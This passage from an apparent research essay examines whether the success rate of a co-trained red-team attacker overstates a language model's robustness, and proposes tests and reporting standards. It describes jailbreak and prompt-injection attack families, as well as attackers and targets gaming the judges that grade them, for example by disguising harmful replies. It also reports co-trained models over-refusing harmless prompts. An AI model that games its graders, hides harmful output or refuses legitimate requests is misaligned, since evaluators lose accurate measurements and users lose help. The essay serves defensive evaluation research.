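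None of the six rates rose, so these tests show no overspecialisation. The improvement was very uneven, largest against random-looking text and almost absent for TAP on the calendar tool. The two models also differ in more than their training on attacks. Shi and colleagues suggest that Gemini 2.5's greater general ability may have made it easier to attack in ordinary language, because models that follow instructions better sometimes follow an attacker's instructions better too. If so, the table understates the effect of the training.

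The same three methods had helped produce the training attacks. The adaptive tests therefore show how Gemini 2.5 handles new attacks from familiar methods, and Shi and colleagues acknowledge that its protection against other methods is unknown.

### When a fresh attacker fails

Beam Search's 0% success rate may mean that Gemini 2.5 had become robust to random-looking text, or that the model no longer gave the search any useful guidance, as happens with gradient masking in image classifiers. TAP's 94.6% on the same task shows that the model was not robust in general.

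Shi and colleagues tested Gemini 2.0 with eight added defences, such as warnings and filters, against three attack methods. In 16 of the 24 combinations, attacks adapted to the defence did at least as well as attacks developed against the undefended model. In the other eight, the adapted attacks did worse than the older ones, which showed that the weakness was still there. Shi and colleagues suspect that the defended model gave the search for attacks a poor signal to follow. Testing with both old attacks and a fresh attacker can therefore catch weaknesses that either alone would miss.

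A fresh attacker may also fail because its settings don't suit the target. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) reports that when attackers learn to disrupt reinforcement learning agents, settings that work well against one defence often fail against another. The paper therefore tunes the attackers separately for each defended agent. It runs 1,296 attackers of one type, 600 of a second and 432 of a third against every agent, whereas earlier evaluations had used as few as 30.

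## Where red-team training differs from evolving programs against tests

Premise 3 is that attacker-target co-training resembles solution-test coevolution in the respects that cause overspecialisation. The narrowing of attackers supports part of this premise. But a language model under attack differs from a sorting network or a cellular automaton in at least six ways, some of which make an overstated robustness figure less likely and others more likely.

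### Targets that start with general knowledge

Evolution has to build most of a program from scratch. Hillis gave his networks their first 32 exchanges, but selection had to find the rest using only test results. A language model has already learned from an enormous amount of text before red-team training begins, so a few attacks may be enough for it to infer a general rule, such as ignoring instructions in untrusted text.

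The robustness gap would shrink if the target learned a general rule. In the invented example with four attack families, the target's failure rates began at 60%, 40%, 40% and 30%, and training mainly fixed the first. If the target had instead learned a rule that cut every rate by 90%, the attacker would succeed 5.65% of the time and the even mix 4.25%. The attacker's figure would then understate robustness by 1.4 points, instead of overstating it by 14.8.

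In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) tried to teach OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini such a rule, known as the instruction hierarchy. It ranks instructions by source, with the system message first, followed by the developer, the user and tool output. Under this rule, the model works down the ranks and at each one keeps only the replies that also satisfy that rank's instructions. If none of the remaining replies would satisfy them, it ignores those instructions.

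The training tasks were simple, such as keeping a PIN secret or including a certain word in every reply. An attacker model wrote lower-ranked messages meant to make the target break these instructions. The attacker's weights stayed fixed, but the attacker could try drafts on the current version of the target and revise them.

The target also became more robust outside these tasks. Its resistance to an internal set of prompt injections rose from 44% to 100%. With a safety policy in the system message, unsafe replies fell from 6.6% to 0.7%. Guo and colleagues also paid 127 people to attack the models, offering bounties for success and the chance to refine their attacks. They succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against the original model and 11.7% against the trained one, even though they made more attempts per task against the trained one (an average of 52, compared with 33).

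However, the rule did not generalise to every test. Resistance on another prompt-injection benchmark, CyberSecEval 2, rose only from 88% to 91%, and the score for conflicts between system and developer instructions stayed at 86%. When Guo and colleagues trained a new attacker against the finished target, the attacker's success rate started low but climbed steadily. AdvGame's Llama target generalised even less evenly, remaining weak against DAN jailbreaks.

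Pretraining also gives the target defences worth preserving. Bullwinkel et al. and Paulus et al. both penalise the target for moving far from its original behaviour, which should make it harder for the target to lose an existing defence while learning a new one. The target can still improve more against some attacks than others, which is enough to produce a misleading robustness figure. On balance, a pretrained start makes overstatement less likely, but the evidence is better for broad improvement than for even improvement.

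### Judges that both sides can exploit

As Popovici notes, a program can check directly whether a sorting network sorts a sequence. This check tests the goal itself, so a network can pass only by sorting. In red teaming, a judge often decides whether a reply is harmful, and both models learn from that decision. The attacker therefore also earns reward for false alarms, and the target also earns reward for harmful replies that the judge misses.

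These incentives push the reported success rate in opposite directions. Suppose that the true success rate stays at 20%, and that the judge initially flags 90% of successful attacks and 5% of failed ones. The reported rate is then 22%. If the attacker learns to cause false alarms, so that the judge flags 20% of failed attacks, the reported rate rises to 34%. If the target instead learns to disguise harmful replies, so that the judge flags only half of successful attacks, the reported rate falls to 14%.

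Attackers do exploit graders. In an example from Wallace and colleagues, the system message bans symbols and pictograms, and the attack only asks, in Chinese, for a reply in Chinese. The grader's check for symbols flags the Chinese characters, so the attack counts as a success. Wallace and colleagues say their attackers often used such ambiguous prompts, and one of their test sets for GPT-5.6 consists of attacks from an attacker that specialised in them.

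Another of their attackers asked for at least 50 nested levels of JSON, a structured text format, when the system message required valid JSON. A target that loses count of its brackets has broken the rule, but the failure reflects its counting more than its resistance to manipulation. Attacks like this make a target look less robust than it is. Guo and colleagues kept their tasks easy so that an attacker could not win by making a task too hard.

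Exploitation by the target is harder to detect, because a well-disguised harmful reply looks like robustness. Bullwinkel and colleagues guard against one form of it by setting the target's reward to zero if the harmful objective is in English and more than 30% of the letters in the target's reply are non-Latin. Without this penalty, the target might avoid a high harm grade just by switching to another language. The penalty is a precaution, so it does not show that their targets had learned to do this.

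A target could in principle learn a simpler disguise, such as apologising and then complying. *A Coin Flip for Safety* cites research in which an apology at the start of a reply shifted judges' preferences by up to 98%. Adding more judges may not help, because the paper also found kinds of request on which judges agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong. However, the errors it measured mostly made attacks look more successful than they were, and it did not test targets that had trained against attackers.

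The closest evidence from co-training comes from a version of AdvGame in which the judge scored each reply separately instead of comparing two. Rewards during training looked better, but the finished Qwen target was less robust:

| AdvGame's judge | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compares two replies | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% |
| Scores each reply separately | 14.1% | 30.8% | 20.7% |

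The figures are attack success rates. Paulus and colleagues suspect that the models learned to exploit the separate scores. But the training curves came from two different judges, so the higher rewards may be partly due to one judge giving higher scores.

Guo and colleagues grade replies in training with short computer programs instead of model judges. They suggest that large-scale co-training may need such graders, because the two models' goals could otherwise drift away from real robustness. But a program can consistently apply the wrong criterion, as the check for symbols did. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, attackers exploited the reward more often when it came from a single programmatic detector than from a model judge with varied instructions. The detectors missed unexpected ways of reaching a harmful goal and sometimes mistook refusals for successes.

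A more capable judge may help somewhat. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* reports that replacing Self-RedTeam's training judge with a newer one improved 8 of 11 safety measures, by 4.0% on average.

Judge error can make a target look more or less robust than it is, though most documented cases understate robustness. Overstatement would be harder to notice, because if a target has learned to hide harmful replies from a judge, that judge will also miss them when the attacks come from a reference set. The robustness gap could then be close to zero even though both measured attack success rates are far too low.

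### Winning by refusing

Unlike a sorting network, a language model can refuse to do its task. A target that refused every request would have an attack success rate of zero, and that figure would be accurate because no attacker could make the model do anything harmful. The figure would not overstate the model's robustness, but it would be a poor guide to the model's quality, since a model that refuses everything is useless.

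Guo and colleagues measured the trade-off between robustness and helpfulness. Some of their training tasks contained harmless requests that looked forbidden, and refusing them counted as a failure. Without these tasks, average robustness rose from 94.1% to 95.7%, but the score for handling harmless requests fell from 95.0% to 83.1%, and helpfulness on a separate safety test fell from 77.3% to 61.3%.

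Some co-trained targets also seem to refuse too much in published figures, but those figures combine two studies with different baselines. Bullwinkel and colleagues' table reports compliance on XSTest, a collection of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. The untrained Qwen model complies with 95.6% of them, Self-RedTeam with 82.8%, AdvGame with 81.2% and AdvGRPO with 93.6% to 95.6%. The Self-RedTeam and AdvGame figures come from Paulus and colleagues, who measured only 82.4% for the untrained model. The next table compares each target with its own baseline and adds harmless prompts from WildJailbreak.

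| Target and method | Measured by | XSTest compliance | WildJailbreak compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, Self-RedTeam | Paulus and colleagues | 82.4% to 82.8% | 100.0% to 98.4% |
| Qwen, AdvGame | Paulus and colleagues | 82.4% to 81.2% | 100.0% to 94.4% |
| Qwen, AdvGRPO, 7B attacker | Bullwinkel and colleagues | 95.6% to 95.6% | 99.2% to 95.6% |
| Qwen, AdvGRPO, 14B attacker | Bullwinkel and colleagues | 95.6% to 93.6% | 99.2% to 88.8% |
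| Llama, Self-RedTeam | Paulus and colleagues | 84.4% to 75.6% | 98.8% to 72.8% |
| Llama, AdvGame | Paulus and colleagues | 84.4% to 88.0% | 98.8% to 69.9% |

On XSTest, none of the methods changed the Qwen model's compliance by more than two points. Over-refusal was much clearer on Llama, where both methods made the target refuse more than a quarter of WildJailbreak's harmless prompts. On Qwen, AdvGRPO's stronger attacker made the target resist more of WildJailbreak's attacks but also refuse more of its harmless prompts, so some of the added robustness may have come from refusing more often overall.

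These refusals did not reflect general caution. AdvGame's Llama target refused about 30% of WildJailbreak's harmless prompts, but it became slightly more likely to answer those in XSTest and still failed on 42% of the DAN attacks. It had apparently learned to refuse prompts with certain features, which many harmless prompts have and many DAN attacks lack. If a target refuses any prompt with features typical of its training partner's attacks, the partner's success rate will overstate the target's robustness to attacks that lack those features.

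Broad refusal therefore reduces the risk of overstating robustness, but refusal that depends on the attacker's style may increase it. All of these co-training methods reward helpfulness, which rules out blanket refusal. The target must then distinguish attacks from harmless requests, and one cue it can use is the style of the attacker it trains with.

### Attacks outside the threat model

Hillis's parasites could contain any sequence of numbers, so no kind of test was excluded. Red-teamers, however, usually work under a threat model that restricts their attacks. In Popovici's notation, they search only a subset of the tests T, and training does not directly pressure the target to resist attacks outside that subset.

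GPT-Red's threat model restricts the attacks it can use. For indirect prompt injection, it may change one tool response or a set of unprivileged files, and it can query the target only a limited number of times. Some tasks also restrict the attack's length or format. When GPT-Red tries to elicit forbidden content, filters reject conversations that no ordinary user would plausibly have, as well as attacks in which GPT-Red supplies the forbidden material and asks only for a translation or similar change.

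Some of these limits reflect what real attackers can do. An outsider who controls a web page normally can't edit the user's private instruction file, so leaving out such edits does not bias the figure. Other limits are choices about which attacks to study. A real attacker might split an attack between two web pages, or write a conversation that looks nothing like ordinary use. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that people may find scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red has not considered. They also say it has had less training on images, multi-turn conversations and requests for forbidden content.

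The effect on the reported figure depends on how common and how successful the excluded attacks are. Suppose attacks within the threat model succeed 4% of the time and excluded ones 40%. If excluded attacks make up a tenth of the reference set, the reference rate is 7.6%, nearly twice the reported figure. A real example is AdvGame's 14-point gap on GCG's unreadable strings, which Paulus and colleagues left out of training.

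Goals can also leave the intended range by accident. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, both trained and untrained attackers had a success rate of zero on some unfamiliar goals. The program that prepared their instructions had changed the goals' details so much that the attackers were pursuing something the detector did not check for. These zeros therefore don't measure the target's robustness.

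A threat model limits which attacks a red-teamer can try. This makes the red-teamer more likely to overstate robustness than a search that can reach every test, unless the reference set has the same limits. Coevolution does not cause this error, because a frozen attacker under the same restrictions would miss the same attacks.

### Ordinary tasks and old attacks

Evolved programs usually have one job, and their selection depends only on the tests in the loop. Language-model developers mix other tasks into red-team training. GPT-5.6 trained on a wide range of ordinary tasks alongside GPT-Red's attacks, and Guo and colleagues added tasks such as writing and using tools. The target model therefore loses reward when a change helps it against the current attacker but damages its ordinary performance.

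This should prevent some forms of overspecialisation, such as the hardened Go program's loss of general playing strength, but it doesn't always succeed. After Guo and colleagues' training, GPT-5-Mini did about as well as before on science and mathematics questions, but its win rate against an older model in ordinary chat fell from 71% to 66%.

Ordinary tasks contain no attacks, so they provide little protection against weaknesses to unfamiliar ones. The AdvGRPO target trained with the 14B attacker scored 73.3% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 73.5% before training, but its resistance to attacks had improved very unevenly. A model can keep its general abilities while its defences work much better against one attacker than against others.

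Variety among the adversarial tasks seems more useful. When Guo and colleagues removed the tasks with only one rule to protect, leaving two harder kinds, average robustness fell from 95.7% to 92.4%. The drop is small, and the number of different tasks changed along with their difficulty, but it suggests that variety can matter even when the tasks are easy.

Developers also reuse old attacks, as OpenAI has done since GPT-5.2, and archives serve the same purpose in coevolution. Both have a similar limit, which is that beating old attacks does not guarantee beating new ones. The hardened Go program, for example, beat its old attackers but often lost to new ones.

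Mixed training therefore makes forgetting less likely, and probably general damage too. Its effect on the robustness gap is uncertain because none of these experiments removed the ordinary tasks or old attacks to see whether the gap grew. If the target keeps its defences against old attacks but the reported figure comes only from the newest attacker, training on old attacks may make that figure less misleading than the attacker's narrow range would suggest.

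### Two models instead of two populations

Hillis's networks and Pagie and Mitchell's automata evolved in large populations, which can contain several designs with different weaknesses. Tests that defeat a minority design can therefore survive alongside tests that defeat the majority. AdvGRPO and AdvGame each train one attacker against one target, so attacks that work on that target don't compete with attacks that would work on others. This makes the range of attacks more likely to narrow, which is one reason OpenAI trained GPT-Red against many targets.

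The difference is smaller on the attackers' side. A language model can write many different attacks, so a single attacker is more like a population of tests than a single test. The attacker can lose this variety during training, but a population can lose its variety too. Hillis's first population settled on a few designs despite its size.

A single attacker and target can also train together without cycling through the same strategies. In a smaller experiment, Wallace and colleagues trained an attacker against a target from the GPT-5 series and saved versions of both during training. Later attackers were better than earlier ones at breaking nearly every version of the target, old or new. Nolfi and Floreano's predators, in contrast, kept losing and rediscovering the same strategies. Because the attacker improved steadily, its later success rates came from a stronger opponent and are less likely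 to overstate the target's robustness.

Choosing one solution from a population can also make that solution look more robust than it is, a problem that training a single target mostly avoids. At the end of a coevolutionary run, the output mechanism (Popovici's term) chooses which solution to keep. Picking the one with the best current score favours luck as well as quality. Suppose that 100 equally good solutions each truly fail 10% of tests, and that each faces its own random sample of 200. The best of them will typically appear to fail only about 5%. A developer who trains one target doesn't have to choose among solutions, although choosing the best of many saved versions by the attacker's success rate would create a smaller bias of the same kind.

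Training a single attacker and target therefore carries a greater risk of narrow attacks and a smaller risk of lucky selection. The narrowness is probably more important, because a larger sample of tests reduces the role of luck but does not add missing kinds of attack. However, researchers have not compared a single pair with a population of attackers and targets given the same total amount of training.

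### How much of the analogy survives

The best argument for the analogy is that an overstated score requires only that the current attacks determine what the target practises and that the same attacks supply its score. Both conditions can hold whether the solution is a list of exchanges or a pretrained model with billions of parameters. The image classifiers that collapsed under one-step training were also neural networks. Of the six differences, only the pretrained start clearly counters this problem, and the DAN and GCG results show that it does so incompletely. Threat models and single pairs make the problem worse.

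The best argument against the prediction is that evolved solutions become weak elsewhere for reasons that apply less to large language models. In de Jong and Pollack's number game, most mutations that raised one number lowered another. A cellular automaton has only 128 entries in its rule table and uses them all for every kind of string, so a change that fixes one string can easily spoil others. A large language model has far more room to add a defence without giving up another, and penalties keep it close to a starting point that already has many defences. This fits the held-out results, in which co-training nearly always reduced the success of unfamiliar attacks. Co-trained models still improve unevenly, but so do models trained on fixed attacks, so coevolution is not needed to explain the unevenness.

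The second case better explains what happens inside the target, but the first is a stronger warning about the score. Premise 3 therefore holds as a claim that a training partner's success rate can mislead, but there is much less support for the claim that language models sacrifice some defences to gain others. The main evidence for such a sacrifice is still the single AdvGame run that became much weaker against DAN attacks.

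## Measurements that would show an overstated robustness figure

When a reference set of attacks succeeds more often than the co-trained attacker, the target may have adapted to that attacker. But the reference attacks may also be stronger, the co-trained attacker may have stopped improving, or the difference may be due to chance. Several measurements from research on coevolution and multi-agent learning can help separate these explanations.

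### Whether current scores rank solutions correctly

Objective fitness correlation is the correlation between the current and general scores of the solutions in one generation. If it is close to 1, the current tests rank the solutions well. If it is close to 0, a high current score does not indicate a better solution, and if it is negative, selection favours the worse solutions.

Yo and de Jong (2007), in *A Comparison of Evaluation Methods in Coevolution*, measured it on a small version of the majority problem that Pagie and Mitchell studied. With nine cells there are only 2^9 = 512 possible strings, so they could run every automaton on every string. The loop itself held 100 automata and 64 strings. They compared four ways of scoring both populations, with ten runs of each:

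- Average score: the share of opponents beaten.
- Weighted score: the same, with more credit for beating strong opponents.
- Average informativeness: 70% average score and 30% a measure of how often the individual distinguishes between two opponents.
- Weighted informativeness: the same, with more credit for distinctions that few others make.

Under all four methods the correlation started high, because the first strings were a random sample of the 512. It fell as the strings evolved, and in individual runs it was sometimes negative. Weighted informativeness kept the highest correlation and produced the best automata, which improved as fast per generation as those from a search that used all 512 strings. The result did not fully carry over to a second problem, deciding whether a string has an odd number of 1s. Weighted informativeness was again the best of the four, but the correlations showed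 no clear pattern, and testing on every string beat all the coevolutionary methods.

A high correlation means the current tests aren't rewarding the wrong solutions, but the scores can still be inflated. Suppose three versions of a target fail on 4%, 8% and 12% of the co-trained attacker's attempts, and on 44%, 48% and 52% of the reference attacks. The correlation is perfect, but the robustness gap is 40 points for each version.

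A developer who trains a single target could calculate the correlation across saved versions of it, using one frozen attacker. The figures from *CHASE* allow a cruder calculation, in which each round has its own attacker. Over the three rounds, the attacker's success rate and the harm score on held-out attacks had a correlation of about −0.96, but three rounds are too few for a reliable estimate.

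### Partners from separate training runs

Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a more direct test of dependence on a training partner, called joint-policy correlation. They trained the same pair of agents several times, changing only the random seed, and then paired every first agent with every second agent. In the resulting table, the diagonal holds the pairs that trained together. If D is the average score on the diagonal and O the average elsewhere, the proportional loss from meeting a stranger is

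(D − O) / D.

In laser tag, one of their games, two agents with a limited view score points by hitting each other with a beam. On the smallest map, the two agents' combined score averaged 30.44 when they had trained together and 20.03 when they had not, a loss of 34.2%. On two larger maps the losses were 62.5% and 71.7%. Training against a mixture of earlier agents cut the three losses to 5.5%, 8.2% and 15.0%. In two other games, which apparently required no coordination, the loss was at most 2.2% even without the mixture.

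For red-teaming, each cell of the table would hold an attack success rate. Suppose three attacker-target pairs average 10% on the diagonal and 25% elsewhere. Differences in general strength can't explain the 15-point gap, because every attacker and every target appears once on the diagonal and twice off it. The targets must resist their own partners better than they resist the other attackers.

Paulus and colleagues filled in part of such a table by running AdvGame's attacker against targets from slightly different runs, and they found no clear sign of dependence. *ACEA* (2026) describes an arena for pairing arbitrary attackers with arbitrary defenders, which could make such tests easier. But attackers and defenders from different projects would differ in more than their random seeds, so a difference between co-trained pairs and other pairs would be harder to interpret.

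The method misses any weakness that all the runs share. If every attacker settles on fictional framings, every target will resist the other attackers about as well as its own, but all the targets may still fail against text in code. A small difference is therefore not evidence of robustness, although a large one is good evidence that a target's resistance depends on its training partner.

### Every attacker checkpoint against every target checkpoint

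Testing every checkpoint (saved version) of the attacker against every checkpoint of the target can reveal forgetting and cycling. It can also show whether the attacker's success rate is falling because the target has improved or because the attacker has got worse.

In *Peer Pressure*, Pahwa, Ge and colleagues (2026) co-trained attackers, which hide security flaws in changes to a program, and defenders, which review those changes. They point out that the defender's reward keeps rising if the attacker stops improving, so the reward alone can't show whether the defender has progressed or the attacker has stalled. They therefore tested each side against the other's original version. The attackers' evasion rate rose from 19% to 37%, and the defenders' accuracy rose from 62% to 89%. Against current defenders, the attackers' evasion rate averaged 14% with no significant trend, so that figure alone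 would not have shown that both sides improved.

A full table can also help a developer choose which version to deploy. Man and colleagues tested every FORK attacker against every guardrail. The attackers' average success rate was 51.0% against the initial guardrail, 36.5% after the first update and 32.7% after the second. Two more updates brought no further improvement, so they deployed the guardrail from the second update. They warn that the table describes training dynamics, not performance on new scenarios, because both sides trained on the 65 scenarios it uses.

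In the table from Wallace and colleagues, later attackers were better against nearly all target checkpoints, so the attacker was not only cycling through old strategies. Its success rate against its current target, by contrast, dipped whenever the target learned to resist a strategy and recovered when the attacker found another. Without the table, a developer who stopped at one of the dips might have mistaken the low rate for lasting robustness.

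This is historical progress rather than global progress, because all the targets come from one run. The attacker trained against the earlier targets, and the later targets descend from them. A target with a different training history might resist the final attacker.

Miconi likens measuring global progress with such a table to testing a classifier on its own training data. He also ran a check with simulated creatures that compete for a box, using every tenth champion from two runs of 500 generations, which needs only a hundredth of the contests of a full table. In one run, some champions of a population beat every opponent from their own run, while in the other run, one population had no champion with a perfect record. But when Miconi added opponents from the other run to each population's tests, the population without perfect records did much better.

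A table from one run can still show overspecialisation if that run produces the right opponents. One of Miconi's champions, from about generation 110, could beat every opponent in the table. Selection replaced it with a creature that did better against the current opponent. The rival population soon evolved a counter-strategy that defeated the replacement, although the old champion could have beaten those later opponents.

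### Subtracting the fresh attacker's general advantage

A fresh attacker trained against the frozen target brings in a different history. But if it succeeds more often than the co-trained attacker, it may just be better at attacking any model. Testing both attackers on the untrained target as well provides a control. The figures here are invented:

| | Final co-trained attacker | Fresh attacker | Difference |
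|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained target | 58% | 60% | 2 points |
| Final target | 12% | 48% | 36 points |

The robustness gap on the final target is 36 points. On the untrained target, which had adapted to neither attacker, the fresh attacker was only 2 points ahead. The subtraction

(48 − 12) − (60 − 58) = 34

leaves 34 points that the fresh attacker's general strength does not explain. The target has not visibly overspecialised, since the fresh attacker's success rate also fell, from 60% to 48%. Training helped far more against the partner than against the other attacker.

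For the subtraction to be valid, the two attackers need equal training budgets and equal numbers of queries to the target. Miconi similarly compares search methods by letting their champions meet only after both searches have used the same number of contests. The attackers should also use their queries in the same way, because Wallace and colleagues found that an attacker that revised its attacks after each reply succeeded more often than one that made the same number of independent attempts.

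The goals, the number of attempts and the judge must also be the same. Judge errors multiply each true difference by the judge's true positive rate minus its false positive rate, so a judge that flags 90% of real successes and 5% of failures would shrink the 34-point difference to about 29. If the judge makes more errors on one attacker's style, the measured difference could be too large or too small.

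Another assumption is that a 2-point advantage on one target would also be worth 2 points on another. This is doubtful when success rates are near 0% or 100%. Suppose the fresh attacker had succeeded 99% of the time against the untrained target and the other attacker 97%. The difference is still 2 points, but the fresh attacker's odds of success are about three times as high. The same advantage in odds would raise a 12% success rate on the final target to about 29%, so general strength could explain 17 points of the gap instead of 2. With the original figures of 58% and 60%, the choice of scale hardly matters, because the same calculation attributes about one point to general strength. The control therefore works best with an untrained target that resists a substantial share of attacks.

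Even if all these assumptions hold, the 34 points could come from the target's adaptation to the co-trained attacker, the fresh attacker's adaptation to the target, or both. The Go experiments showed that an attacker's adaptation alone can produce a large gap. A further test is to give the co-trained attacker another round against the frozen target, with the same budget as the fresh attacker. If its success rate climbs from 12% to nearly 48%, the original figure was low mainly because the target had adapted last. If it stays near 12%, the attacker has probably become too specialised to find the remaining weaknesses.

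Pahwa and colleagues' results allow a similar subtraction with real data, but for unfamiliar software rather than unfamiliar attackers. The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of a defender's accuracy on flawed changes and its accuracy on clean changes. Guessing would score 50%.

| Defender | Application used in training | Four unseen applications | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 61.4% | 55.9% | 5.5 points |
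| Four defenders, no co-training | 83.2% | 62.2% | 21.0 points |
| Co-trained | 87.0% | 64.8% | 22.2 points |

The co-trained defender's score on the familiar application greatly overstates its accuracy elsewhere. After subtracting the untrained model's 5.5-point gap, the excess is 16.7 points for the co-trained defender and 15.5 for the defenders without co-training, so nearly all of it appears without coevolution. Attributing a robustness gap to co-training requires a comparison of this kind, with a target trained for equally long on fixed attacks.

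### How many attempts are enough

An attack that never succeeds in 100 independent attempts may still have a success rate of about 3%. At that rate, the chance of seeing no successes is 0.97^100, or just under 5%. After n attempts without a success, rates up to about 3/n remain plausible. Ruling out rates above 0.05%, the figure OpenAI published for GPT-Red's direct attacks on Sol, would take about 6,000 attempts without a success.

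Attempts are often not independent. If 100 attempts consist of ten at each of ten goals, and all the attempts at a goal succeed or fail together, they provide no more information than ten independent attempts. Zero successes would then be compatible with a true success rate as high as 26%. A narrow attacker creates the same problem when it sends 100 versions of one attack.

Subtraction makes the adjusted gap less certain. With 100 independent attempts in each cell of the invented table, the 95% margin of error is about 12 points on the unadjusted gap of 36 and about 18 points on the adjusted gap of 34. The adjusted gap would still be clearly above zero, but a true difference of 10 points would be hard to detect. In Man and colleagues' table, one scenario out of 65 changes a rate by about 1.5 points, so the table can't be used to determine which of two similar guardrails is better.

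More attempts on one pair of models also can't show how much the result would change if the developer repeated the training. Pahwa and colleagues repeated their main comparisons with at least 12 random seeds and found a standard deviation of about 1.5 points between runs. Man and colleagues trained each version of their system only once, as do many others who train attackers and targets together.

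Fresh attackers also vary, and some will miss a weakness that others find. Training several and using the most successful is a sensible way to look for the worst case. However, the best of several results is partly luck, so the developer needs to retest the chosen attacker on new goals. The subtraction is fair only if the developer also chooses the co-trained attacker from the same number of candidates.

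### Withholding whole attack families

Holding out individual attacks can show that a target has not just memorised its training examples, but it can't show how the target handles a different kind of attack. Testing that requires keeping a whole family of attacks out of training. The developer can train several targets, each without a different family, such as role-play or translation, and test each target on the family left out of its training.

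A developer needs the target's failure rates from before training to tell overspecialisation from learning that mostly fails to generalise, since both produce a large robustness gap. Suppose that an untrained target fails on 40% of translation attacks. If the rate is 15% after training without translation attacks, the target has learned something general. If it is still 38%, its learning applies mainly to the families it practised on, and its training partner's success rate will overstate its robustness to translation. If it has risen to 55%, the target has overspecialised.

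Withholding an attack family from training is difficult when the attacker can write anything. It may rediscover translation attacks on its own or combine translation with role-play, so the developer has to label the training attacks and remove those that belong to the withheld family. If the labelling misses some, the target trains on them and appears to generalise better than it does. The test attacks should also come from a different author than the training attacks, unlike those in GPT-5.6's tests on held-out tasks, which GPT-Red apparently wrote.

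### What a robustness report should disclose

Chouldechova and colleagues criticise mismatched definitions of attack success rate, which can occur even within one paper. Wallace and colleagues define the rate in one experiment as the share of test cases in which at least one attack works, but in their live tests of GPT-5.6 they use the average over all attempts.

To let readers judge whether a figure overstates robustness, a report would need to give:

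- the attacker's training history, including whether the target trained on its attacks and which of the two adapted last
- the definition of the success rate, the number of attempts per goal, and whether the attacker could revise its attacks after seeing replies
- the number of goals, successes and separate training runs, not only a percentage
- the judge, its measured error rates, and whether the target trained with the same judge
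- success rates for each attack family before and after training, with any withheld families marked
- the results of the same attackers on the untrained target
- the share of harmless requests that the target still answers
- the limits on the attacker, and any safeguards outside the model

Some recent papers already disclose some of this information. In a separate jailbreak experiment, Pahwa and colleagues report success rates of 4.6% and 5.3% from two judges that they had not used in training. Wallace and colleagues say their live tests left out system-level safeguards, so the success rates are higher than real attackers would achieve. Man and colleagues say attackers trained against the frozen guardrail might find failures that their own tests missed.

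Reports should also include fresh attackers that failed, with their training budgets and their results against the untrained target. If an attacker also fails against the untrained target, its failure against the final target is very weak evidence of robustness.
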